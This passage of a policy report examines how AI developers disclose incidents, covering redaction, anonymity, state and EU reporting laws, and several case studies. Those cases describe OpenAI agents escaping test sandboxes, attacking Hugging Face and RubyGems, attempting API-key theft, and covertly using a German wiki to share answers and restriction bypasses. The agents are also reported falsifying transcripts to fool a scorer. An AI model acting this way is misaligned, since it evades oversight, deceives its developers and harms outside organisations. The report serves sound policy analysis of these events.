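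Developers can disclose basic facts, such as how many times their agents have escaped, without revealing trade secrets. Explaining causes without revealing them is harder, but developers have explained some causes publicly without giving much away. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model more flattering to users. According to Ezell and colleagues, OpenAI suspected several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. Rivals could use that explanation to check their own models for the same effect, but not to copy OpenAI's methods. The next month, xAI's Grok chatbot began to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI disclosed that somebody had changed Grok's system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model.

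Sometimes, though, the information a developer wants to keep secret is the evidence outsiders need. GPT-4 could draw a unicorn in TikZ, a tool for making graphics with code. Bucknall and colleagues point out that this is less impressive if the training data contained many similar drawings. Only someone who can examine the data can tell whether the model was reasoning or imitating. Similarly, an outsider who wants to know why OpenAI's internal model was so persistent would probably have to know how OpenAI trained it. OpenAI could not redact those details and still answer the question.

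The developers' claim is therefore true of some important records, mainly those that explain causes or show whether safeguards were adequate. But it supports withholding those records only from the public, because an outsider bound by confidentiality can read the training details and report whether they matter.

### Methods of separation

Redaction works best on discrete items, such as a name, a password or a line of attack code. An editor can replace each item with its own label, so that readers can see the same password appear at 10:02 and again at 14:40 without learning what it is. Bucknall and colleagues suggest similarly giving each version of a model an arbitrary identifier. An evaluator could then check that the version it tested was the one on sale without learning anything about how the developer had built it. Redaction works less well on long passages of free text, because readers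 can infer a missing word from its context, and whoever writes the report could hide confidential information in the text.

A developer can also prepare separate versions of a report, and Pustozerova and colleagues suggest adjusting the detail for the public, for researchers reproducing the incident and for courts. A researcher who wants to reproduce an incident needs the agent's full input, its memory and the exact version of each tool, but can usually do without the customer's real name. A court may need the name and proof that nobody has altered the log, but most members of the public need neither. The developer therefore has to log far more than it will disclose.

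Delayed release suits information that becomes less sensitive over time, such as flaws that companies later fix and training methods that go out of date. It is less suited to user conversations, because a medical question that somebody asked a chatbot is just as private five years later.

Outsiders can also get answers without seeing the records. An outsider can write a program that runs on the developer's data and returns only the result. A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical way to prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer could use one to prove that a particular model achieved a particular score without revealing its weights, the numbers that make up the model. A secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a chip, can run the evaluator's test on the developer's model while hiding the test from the developer and the model from the evaluator.

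Enclaves are still at an early stage. In the demonstration that Bucknall and colleagues describe, the evaluator could only run benchmarks, and the setup revealed the model's architecture. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders and specialists for *AI Security Priorities*. Those consulted ranked confidential computing, which relies on enclaves, fourth in importance among ways to improve AI security, and better sharing of information and incidents second. Some of the paper's authors work for companies that sell AI security services and could profit from its recommendations.

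With all these techniques, somebody has to think of the question in advance. A program can count the transcripts that mention a password, but METR's team would probably not have learned from it who "PHASEONE" was. A proof about a set of logs is also only as reliable as the logs, which may be incomplete or falsified.

### Why removing the company's name protects little

Regulators in other industries often publish incident reports without naming the company. This works much less well for frontier AI, because so few companies could have filed the report.

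Suppose a regulator receives a report from one of six frontier developers and publishes it without the name. A reader who knows nothing else has a one in six chance of guessing correctly, or about 17%. But the regulator has to leave some details in, or nobody will learn anything. It keeps three:

- The incident happened during a cybersecurity test that used several agents at once. The reader knows from company blogs that only four of the six run such tests, so the chance rises to 25%.
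- The model was unreleased. Only two of those four were testing an unreleased model that month, so the chance is now 50%.
- A contractor had built the test environment. Only one of the two uses contractors, so the reader knows which company it was.

If the report had come from one of 5,000 hospitals, and its details ruled out the same proportion, five in six, more than 800 hospitals would remain. The details are no more revealing in the AI case, but the company is easier to identify because there are far fewer candidates. A rival developer can narrow the list further than an ordinary reader can, because it can also rule itself out.

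The regulator could replace the written account with a form with fixed categories. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend categories coarse enough that each contains a sufficient number of reports. A form with three questions and five possible answers to each has 125 combinations of answers. If the six developers file 60 reports a year, spread at random across those combinations, about 62% of the reports will have a combination that no other report shares. With only two questions and three answers to each, there are nine combinations and an average of nearly seven reports in each. But those seven might all come from the same company, so the regulator has to check how many companies, rather than how many reports, share each combination. The shorter form also provides much less information, especially about unusual incidents, which may be the ones other developers most need to hear about.

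Published totals can also reveal what competitors have filed. If the regulator publishes a category only when it contains at least five reports, a company that filed four in a published category knows that a competitor filed at least one.

Something similar happened before Anthropic's papers on lattice cryptography came out. Charles Hoskinson, one of the people Anthropic had briefed, posted a hash of one paper's title so that he could later prove he had known it. A hash is a short code that anyone can compute from a text but nobody can turn back into the text directly. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how Michael DeBono recovered the title with the help of two AI models, basically by guessing every plausible one. A developer's name would be far easier to recover from a hash, since there would be only six names to try.

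Leaving out a developer's name still gives it some protection, because a good guess at its identity is weaker evidence in court than a signed report, and many readers won't try to guess. But a regulator that promises developers anonymity probably can't deliver it.

### Evaluators have secrets too

A developer that sees an evaluator's test questions can train its model on them, deliberately or by accident. The score then measures how well the model remembers the answers, not how well it would do on new questions. Some tests also contain dangerous information, for example about cyberattacks.

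Bucknall and colleagues describe a mutual privacy problem between evaluators and developers, in which each side needs to know something the other wants to keep secret. The evaluator needs to know about the model's training, which the developer wants to hide. The developer needs to know that the evaluator is staying within the agreed limits and keeping data secure. It may want to watch the evaluator's work to make sure, but that would reveal the questions the evaluator wants to keep secret.

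Evaluators usually concede by sending their questions to the developer, since most tests of proprietary models run through the developer's servers, where it could record every question. Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify a developer's promise not to record them. The creators of ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract reasoning, therefore tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private one.

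Even without the questions, a developer can benefit from knowing how the evaluator will score the test. If the evaluator measures only the share of dangerous requests that a filter catches, the developer can raise the score by blocking almost everything. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen, which programmed cars to recognise the official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and to control emissions properly only during the test. An AI developer usually knows when a test is taking place, so it could supply a different version of the model without having to detect the test.

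After one early audit, Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluator find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about the evaluator's approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that the developer could provide most of that help by telling the evaluator more about the model. The evaluator might waste some time rediscovering what the developer already knew, but would stay independent.

A neutral intermediary could see both sides' secrets and tell each side only what it needs to know. But developers would have to give up some control, and they have little reason to do so now. Because evaluations are voluntary, a developer that dislikes an evaluator's terms can refuse to take part. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a badly designed legal requirement could give evaluators too much power and put the security of models at risk.

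### A hard case: weaknesses in encryption

The case for secrecy is strongest when a discovery could cause great harm and nobody can fix the problem quickly. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that they had made such discoveries.

Anthropic had published earlier findings in detail. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, released in July 2026, describes attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened form of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. According to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*, HAWK's developers withdrew it from the US standards process the day after the paper's release. Publication also let outsiders check the work. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green explains that the HAWK attack was very easy to verify, because anyone could run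 the code against a weaker version of the scheme and see it recover the keys within hours. The AES result was harder to check and needed expert attention.

In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been in private talks with the US government since the summer. They had told the National Security Agency (NSA) that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

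On December 2 the NSA publicly urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to resist quantum computers. The next day the New York Times reported that the agency had earlier asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to limit any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. As of December 4, neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied the request (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei reported that one fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the work.

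*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), supported being careful about disclosing discoveries but opposed slowing discovery itself. Goldwasser argued that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few AI companies. The article disclosed that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

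In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI cited her argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries. They confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and said these posed no immediate threat to the public. They had reported the weaknesses promptly to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They would not publish their methods or the exact timelines of the discoveries. AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) reported that the statement appeared to confirm that both companies were continuing their tests.

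Withholding the methods seems justified because people can protect themselves without knowing them, by switching to the new standards, which the companies say do not share the weaknesses. Many are already hurrying to switch. WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems* reported that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, had moved its deadline from 2029 to 2027. The companies were therefore able to warn people without releasing the dangerous information, even though that information was the discovery itself.

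The separation was imperfect because announcing which standards were safe also narrowed down where an attacker should look, and knowing that a weakness exists makes it more worthwhile to search for one. Outsiders also cannot judge how serious the problem is. The best public evidence is the word of people who have been briefed. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* quotes one of them, Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, as saying that the "discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". The companies could prove that a practical attack worked by decrypting a message chosen by an outsider, without revealing their method, but they can't do this for an attack that would still need an enormous amount of computing power.

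Withholding the timelines is harder to justify. An adversary might learn from exact dates how much work the discoveries took, but outsiders could also use them to check whether the companies had reported the weaknesses as promptly as they say. Even rough dates would help with that. The companies could also share more about their failed attacks. The cryptographers who reviewed Anthropic's November papers asked AI developers to disclose what they had tried, which systems had resisted attack and how much effort they had put into each. A list of the resistant systems would give attackers little help, and would help everyone else decide which ones to trust.

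The case does not show that developers should decide alone, because Anthropic and OpenAI consulted the government, which could weigh risks that the companies could not. But the NSA is not a neutral judge either. It collects foreign intelligence as well as protecting American secrets, so it has its own reasons to want to know about weaknesses before others do.

The case also does not justify permanent secrecy. If Goldwasser is right that others will make the same discoveries, withholding the methods only gives people time to switch. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching their systems in the first half of 2027, while the American and British authorities aim for everyone to finish by the start of 2031. The companies' statement gave no date for publishing the methods.

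## Confidential reporting to governments and other developers

Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about the weaknesses they had found in encryption well before they told the public. Many people who accept that developers have real secrets would like them to share incident records in the same way, in confidence, with those who can act on them. Other developers can check their own models for the same flaw. Governments can investigate, warn likely victims and order changes. Both can read details that a developer would redact from a public report. But so far the legal duties to report have not covered most of the events that prompted calls for reporting, and it is unclear how widely agencies share the reports they receive.

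### Sharing among developers

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information with each other. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), anything they share must fall into one of three categories:

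- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that could compromise a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks (inputs that get round a model's safeguards) or poisoned training data.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or tamper with them. Members can share who the attackers are and how they work.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

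Members may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards, designing evaluations and preparing for incidents.

The attack on Hugging Face seems to fit the third category, since it involved both hacking and autonomy. But the agreement is voluntary, so a member can tell the others that its model has a worrying ability without sharing the transcripts that show it.

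Several important developers are not members of the Forum, including xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Hugging Face, the victim of the best-known incident. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found no public evidence that xAI systematically shared information about incidents or model failures with other companies. Chinese rules require Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai to report unlawful AI-generated content to the authorities, but those rules are not specifically about catastrophic risks. The Forum says it wants to add other frontier companies and explore sharing information with governments.

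Little is known about how members use the agreement. The Future of Life Institute called the details "unclear" in 2025. In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum described the first year's results as promising and said that sharing had led to concrete improvements at member firms, but did not name any of them.

There is better evidence of one developer learning from another's public statement. After OpenAI acknowledged the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched about 141,000 logs of its own tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems, because somebody had mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, described the search to California legislators on August 10 and said that publication of the incident had made it possible, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing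 Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). The confidential channel exists to produce this kind of learning, but the example does not prove that the channel failed, because OpenAI may also have warned the Forum's members privately.

Competition gives members a reason to withhold information. A developer that reports a capability of concern also tells its competitors how far its unreleased model has progressed. They can promise not to use that knowledge commercially, but they will still have it. A member can also benefit from the others' warnings without contributing anything.

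Competition law is another obstacle because it forbids rivals to agree on prices or output, and courts can treat an exchange of sensitive business information as evidence of such an agreement. A warning about an unreleased model may reveal a company's product plans. If several companies then held back similar models, a court might ask whether they had agreed to restrict supply. The Frontier Model Forum says it built legal and technical arrangements to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. The Forum's narrow categories and list of permitted uses probably help with both.

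Companies may also fear that a candid conversation with other developers will create a duty to report to a regulator. The Frontier Model Forum advises keeping such conversations separate from regulatory reporting. In its slides for NIST's workshop *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), it says that it is "not involved in mandatory incident reporting". This separation probably makes members more candid, but it also means that governments cannot rely on the Forum for information.

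### The four kinds of reportable incident

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers to report "critical safety incidents". Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that all three define the term identically. The text of California's SB 53, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), lists four kinds:

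1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

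A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

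The first three categories require actual harm. If a foreign government stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report the theft under the first category until somebody was hurt. Arnold and Llerena argue that model theft and loss of control should be reportable even without harm, because the government will already know about any incident that has killed people or caused a billion dollars of damage.

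SB 53 also covers only frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It encourages but does not require developers to report incidents with smaller models. Guru told the legislators that one of the models in Anthropic's incidents was not a frontier model.

### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face attack?

The attack injured nobody and caused far less than a billion dollars of damage, so only the fourth category could apply. In July 2026, Arnold and Llerena divided that category into three elements and found uncertainty in each.

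They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, since the agents tried to pass its test with stolen answers. But they noted that the agents might have just used every available means to solve the task, and that nobody outside OpenAI yet knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. METR reported in August that the agents had falsified some transcripts, apparently to fool the automated scorer rather than a human. OpenAI could argue that a scorer measures performance and is not one of the developer's "controls or monitoring". The state could reply that OpenAI relies on its scorers to find out what its models can do, so fooling one subverts its monitoring. The statute does not define "controls" or "monitoring".

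The second element is whether the deception took place outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think this element is arguably met, because the test was supposed to elicit hacking in a controlled environment, not deception or an attack on a real company. The wording favours their reading, because "this behavior" refers to deceiving the developer. If the exclusion covered every safety test, a developer would never have to report deception it found while testing for something else.

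Increased catastrophic risk is the hardest element to establish. Arnold and Llerena note that the attack did limited financial harm and fell far short of the mass casualties in the statute. Almost any improvement in a model's abilities also adds some risk. The statute does list autonomous cyberattacks and evasion of a developer's control among the ways a catastrophe could happen, and OpenAI's agents did both. But it sets no baseline for comparing the risk and no threshold for a "material" increase.

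They concluded that it was unclear whether OpenAI had to report. California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives the reports. Jonathan Snow, the deputy director in charge of its homeland security division, told the August 10 hearing that the incident had not met the threshold, but did not say which element was missing. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Snow spoke 16 days before METR and OpenAI published their reports, so unless OpenAI had briefed the agency privately, Cal OES reached its conclusion without the evidence about falsified transcripts.

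The case illustrates what Arnold and Llerena see as the basic flaw in the fourth category. Somebody has to investigate to find out whether a model deceived its developer, or whether an event shows greater risk, but a report is supposed to give the government the information it needs to decide whether to investigate. Meanwhile, the developer decides whether its own incident qualifies.

By August, OpenAI also wanted a broader law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes OpenAI's proposal to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face attack fits that description well. However, the quoted passage covers monitoring, which helps the state only if developers must also report what they find.

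California's agencies probably cannot fix the definition of "critical safety incident" themselves. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to review the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer" every year, but not that one. Snow said Cal OES was evaluating the thresholds and would work with the legislature if they had to change. New York's regulator has more discretion. The state's law allows it to consider additional reporting requirements, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

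The Frontier Model Forum opposes a much broader definition, arguing that too many minor reports would hide the serious ones and that near misses belong in voluntary channels. Its members would have to file the reports, so they have an interest in keeping the duty narrow, but any regulator has to consider the volume. The volume would probably be manageable in this industry. If each of six developers had the 80 or so incidents that California alleges at OpenAI, the agency would receive about 500 reports, and the law requires only a short statement in each.

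### Deadlines, contents and readers

New York and Illinois allow less time than California.

| State | Ordinary deadline | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | Duty begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | 24 hours | January 1, 2026 |
| New York | 72 hours | 24 hours | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois | 72 hours | 24 hours | 2027 or 2028 |

Published accounts give different start dates for Illinois's frontier AI safety law. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) says the law takes effect at the beginning of 2027, while *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) lists incident reporting among the duties that begin on January 1, 2028.

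California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident. City & State (2025) reported that New York's duty would also apply when a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred, which should make it harder to postpone a report by continuing to investigate. Neither rule helps much if the developer doesn't notice the incident. In July 2026, an Anthropic model being tested sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. A 72-hour deadline could have shortened the delay of more than two months by only days.

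A report under SB 53 has to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. IRMI lists the same four items for New York. A developer could have covered the Hugging Face attack in a paragraph without explaining how hard the test environment was to escape, what incentives the agents had, how OpenAI detected the attack or whether there had been earlier warnings. Arnold and Llerena think policymakers need to know all of this.

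A short first report is sensible, since developers cannot establish causes in three days. But under SB 53, a developer that learns more "may" file an amended report but does not have to, and the statute gives Cal OES no specific power to demand one.

Large developers must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The state could learn from these summaries about unreleased models like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack, even when no reportable incident has occurred. Only staff with a specific need to know may read the summaries.

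Cal OES or the attorney general may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security. The public cannot obtain the reports because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public-records law. The legislature reasoned that publication could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. From January 2027, Cal OES must also produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information for the legislature and the governor. It will be difficult to make that report both anonymous and informative because there are so few frontier developers.

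Large developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million, face a penalty of at most $1 million per violation for failing to report, which is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Only the attorney general can sue for it. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but face no penalty under that provision.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice gives the details. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, companies that sign the code must report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, send an update every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and submit a final report within 60 days of resolving it. They must describe the chain of events, the model's role, the harm,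 the people affected, the root cause and the corrective actions. This is far more than any of the three American states requires.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. According to Fischer and Presta, the office judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack. The Act's definition of a serious incident requires death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding. If the AI Office tries to penalise OpenAI for an inadequate report, OpenAI could argue that it had no duty to file one.

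Article 78 of the Act requires the authorities enforcing it to protect the trade secrets and other confidential information they obtain. But its fifth paragraph allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU, provided they have a confidentiality agreement. Arnold and Llerena suggest that the United States use this route to learn about incidents from the AI Office. These could include incidents at American companies.

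### Washington's steps in October 2026

Fischer and Presta wrote on November 30 that no federal law clearly requires developers to report when their models break out of a test. The administration began asking for reports in October, after Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. Anthropic had told the model to use a practice copy of the form, but the copy failed to load.

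Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, then said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and act quickly to remedy any harm. A few days later, the task force asked Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, to design a reporting process for developers. The next day, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while developers train and test AI agents.

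The agencies' definition suits the Hugging Face attack much better than the states' definitions. A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the measures its operator uses to limit the task or preserve human oversight. It counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, and no proof of deception or catastrophic risk is required. The agencies define a near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident, and they provide channels for sharing both with them. They advise developers to keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agents did, analyse the root cause and strengthen their controls before restarting.

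The definition of a control incident excludes events that an attacker directs. If an email with hidden instructions made a travel agency's AI agent leak a customer's passport, the leak would not count, because the agent was following an outsider's instructions. The task force's demand seems broader, since it covers breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

None of these steps had created a clear legal duty by the end of November. The practices are voluntary, and although the task force said "must", no statute clearly supports that requirement. In early November, Hoefer described the federal reporting system as something the government was still building. The White House Accord, under which the largest developers promised controls and audits in September, was also voluntary.

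A designated recipient would be useful even without penalties. Fischer and Presta recount that when OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Australia's Medicare system, it waited a month to tell the government and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

### Whether the reports go any further

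The main objection to confidential reporting is that the information may stop at the first agency that receives it. Arnold and Llerena, who favour stronger reporting laws, take this seriously. They argue that most of the cost of a report comes from producing it, so society bears that cost for little benefit if the report stays inside an agency with little authority. They criticise state laws that restrict the sharing of companies' internal risk assessments, and give the example of important findings "locked away in a state agency in Illinois".

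California's SB 53 allows but does not require Cal OES to pass on incident reports, and the permitted recipients do not include other developers or affected parties. The law also lets Cal OES accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of its own. The state could then receive fewer reports, because the federal rule need not require that any be sent to California.

Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether an agency is doing its job. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, asked Snow whether Cal OES had received any reports through its portal. He said the agency was working with OpenAI and Anthropic but gave no number. A count would not reveal trade secrets, and if the chair of the responsible committee could not get one in public, other people have little chance of judging how well the system works.

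Supporters of confidential reporting can reply that agencies already pass on sensitive warnings. Snow said Cal OES coordinates with CISA, the FBI, other states and private security companies. John Lindsay of OpenAI told the same hearing that his company had begun telling government AI institutes in the United States and Britain what it had learned about safe testing. Confidential sharing can also reveal much more than publication. For example, OpenAI let METR read about 1,300 transcripts that it would not release.

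The state laws don't yet take advantage of this because they require so little. Bauer-Kahan said the companies' voluntary public statements had probably been more helpful than anything SB 53 would have produced. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report that largely supports the law, says California still has to ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. Agencies also need staff who can use that information. The Frontier Model Forum warns that having a way to receive reports does not give an institution the capacity to act on them.

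The objection is therefore strong against the present rules but weaker against confidential reporting in general. A legislature could require the agency to publish how many reports it receives and to warn other developers within days when they may share a flaw. Arnold and Llerena propose letting governments warn vulnerable companies and, where appropriate, the public. A warning would not have to include the report itself. For example, Anthropic found its three break-ins by looking for tests in which its models had reached the internet. An agency could tell every developer to run the same search without revealing whose models had escaped or how.

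## The argument for publishing incident records

Other developers can learn what to look for from a confidential warning, but everyone else has to trust that the developer and the agency have picked out what matters. Many people think that requires too much trust and want developers to publish at least part of the record.

Supporters of publication point out that a developer knows far more about its own incidents than anyone else does. They also argue that outsiders find things insiders miss or keep quiet about, and that people exposed to a risk are entitled to know about it. Without these further claims, the developer's greater knowledge could be a reason to let it decide whether to publish.

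### What supporters want published

Public-interest groups have mostly asked for rules rather than the publication of incident records. Dozens of them signed Public Citizen's *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), an open letter calling for a congressional investigation and legally binding standards. The signatories argue that the public and other organisations should not bear most of the risk of frontier AI development.

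Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, wants the law to ensure that the public hears about the next incident, whichever company it comes from. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, quotes him as saying that "voluntary disclosure has its limits". Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, has also argued for mandatory rules. Representative Greg Casar and his colleagues went further and asked for the logs of the Hugging Face attack.

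Some researchers care more about the quality of what companies publish. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that transparency will be unreliable until there are standards for incident reports and for the analysis that follows. They also want reporting to cover everyone who supplies or deploys a system, because the developer of an open model (one that anyone can download and run) often cannot see what happens to it.

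These demands require very different amounts of work. A company can announce an incident in one sentence, but a proper analysis takes weeks, and somebody has to redact the logs line by line. Objections about security and trade secrets apply mainly to the logs.

### The German wiki

DseWiki, a 25-year-old German-language wiki for programmers, had received only 20 edits in the decade before OpenAI's agents began using it as a message board in May 2026. Researchers connected with the nonprofit Nightingale Collective found the agents' posts in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised AI activity. They published about 18,000 of the posts on September 4, as Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues (2026) describe in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*.

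The agents were working on timed research tasks, usually with five questions. In one example, an agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question and then a break of about 43 minutes, but much less time for each later question. An agent could do far better if others had left the answers where it could read them. OpenAI had intended the agents to read web pages but not write to them. The agents found a way to use their reading access to post on the wiki, and shared answers and ways around OpenAI's restrictions.

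Activity jumped on June 16. Three days later, an agent noticed that the wiki's administrator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and made a backup page whose name started with "ZZZ" so that it would last longer. On June 20 an agent posted a trick for getting past the network restrictions, and 14 minutes later another claimed to have used it successfully.

The researchers infer from the site's visitor records that OpenAI found the board on June 21, when internet addresses linked to the company first appeared there. The agents' activity stopped almost completely the next day. Thirty-three such addresses visited the site on June 26. If the inference is right, OpenAI's staff were reading the board 18 days before other OpenAI agents began attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI has not said when it learned of the wiki.

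OpenAI did not disclose that its agents had hijacked a German website until outsiders made it public. Seetharaman and Satter, in *Exclusive-OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, cite two people who said that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Four people told them that some investigators wanted a wider inquiry but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI said it was false that its lawyers had discouraged investigation.

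Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* includes the company's full explanation. OpenAI said it had usually treated misalignment, meaning behaviour its developers did not intend, as a research matter to cover in publications, and it regarded the wiki as similar to instances it had already shared. It had instead handled the Hugging Face case under the usual procedure for a security incident, disclosing its role the day after it began working with Hugging Face. OpenAI added that the AI industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment and that it needed to expand its own practices.

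This explanation is partly sound, because the researchers also believe that different agents attacked Hugging Face, which was a reason to leave the wiki out of a report on that attack. But outsiders could not judge whether the wiki resembled the earlier examples until they had seen it. The posts showed agents cooperating to get round restrictions on an ordinary research task, which makes it harder to blame such behaviour on tests that ask for hacking. This evidence would have been useful to readers of the August reports on Hugging Face, neither of which explicitly mentioned the wiki.

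Publication in June would have given other developers and website owners more than two months' extra notice. It might not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, since OpenAI apparently had the information and did not stop it.

The law did not clearly require more. The European Commission confirmed on September 7 that it had received an incident report about the wiki from OpenAI, but would not say when the report arrived. OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice, which sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that a wiki full of agents' messages does not fit neatly into either category.

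### The RubyGems intrusion

RubyGems hosts add-on software packages for the programming language Ruby. On May 12, 2026, a member of its security team announced a major attack. Someone had uploaded more than 2,000 malicious packages in two days, according to TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure*, and RubyGems closed new sign-ups for four days. The packages made the servers of RubyDoc, a documentation service, fetch publicly available documents from British local government websites, which baffled security researchers.

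Four months later, three of the wiki report's four authors attributed the attack to OpenAI's agents. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their name or author field. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*, the agents had also accessed 49 of the same files as the wiki agents, and 1,397 packages mentioned a web-reading service that the wiki agents had used heavily. OpenAI then confirmed that the agents were its own.

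The match between the two incidents is the best evidence for releasing detailed records. It depended on file lists and the agents' small habits, which a short summary of the wiki incident would probably have omitted. Someone writing such a summary could not have known that those details would identify the culprit in another case.

OpenAI's statement said its agents had used RubyGems to "carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information". The tasks may well have been benign, but the agents also tried to steal users' API keys, which let software act in a user's name, through a flaw that RubyGems patched more than two months later. RubyGems told the researchers that the method could have worked under certain conditions, but that extensive reviews found no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Anyone who read and understood the agents' records in May could have warned RubyGems about the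 flaw then.

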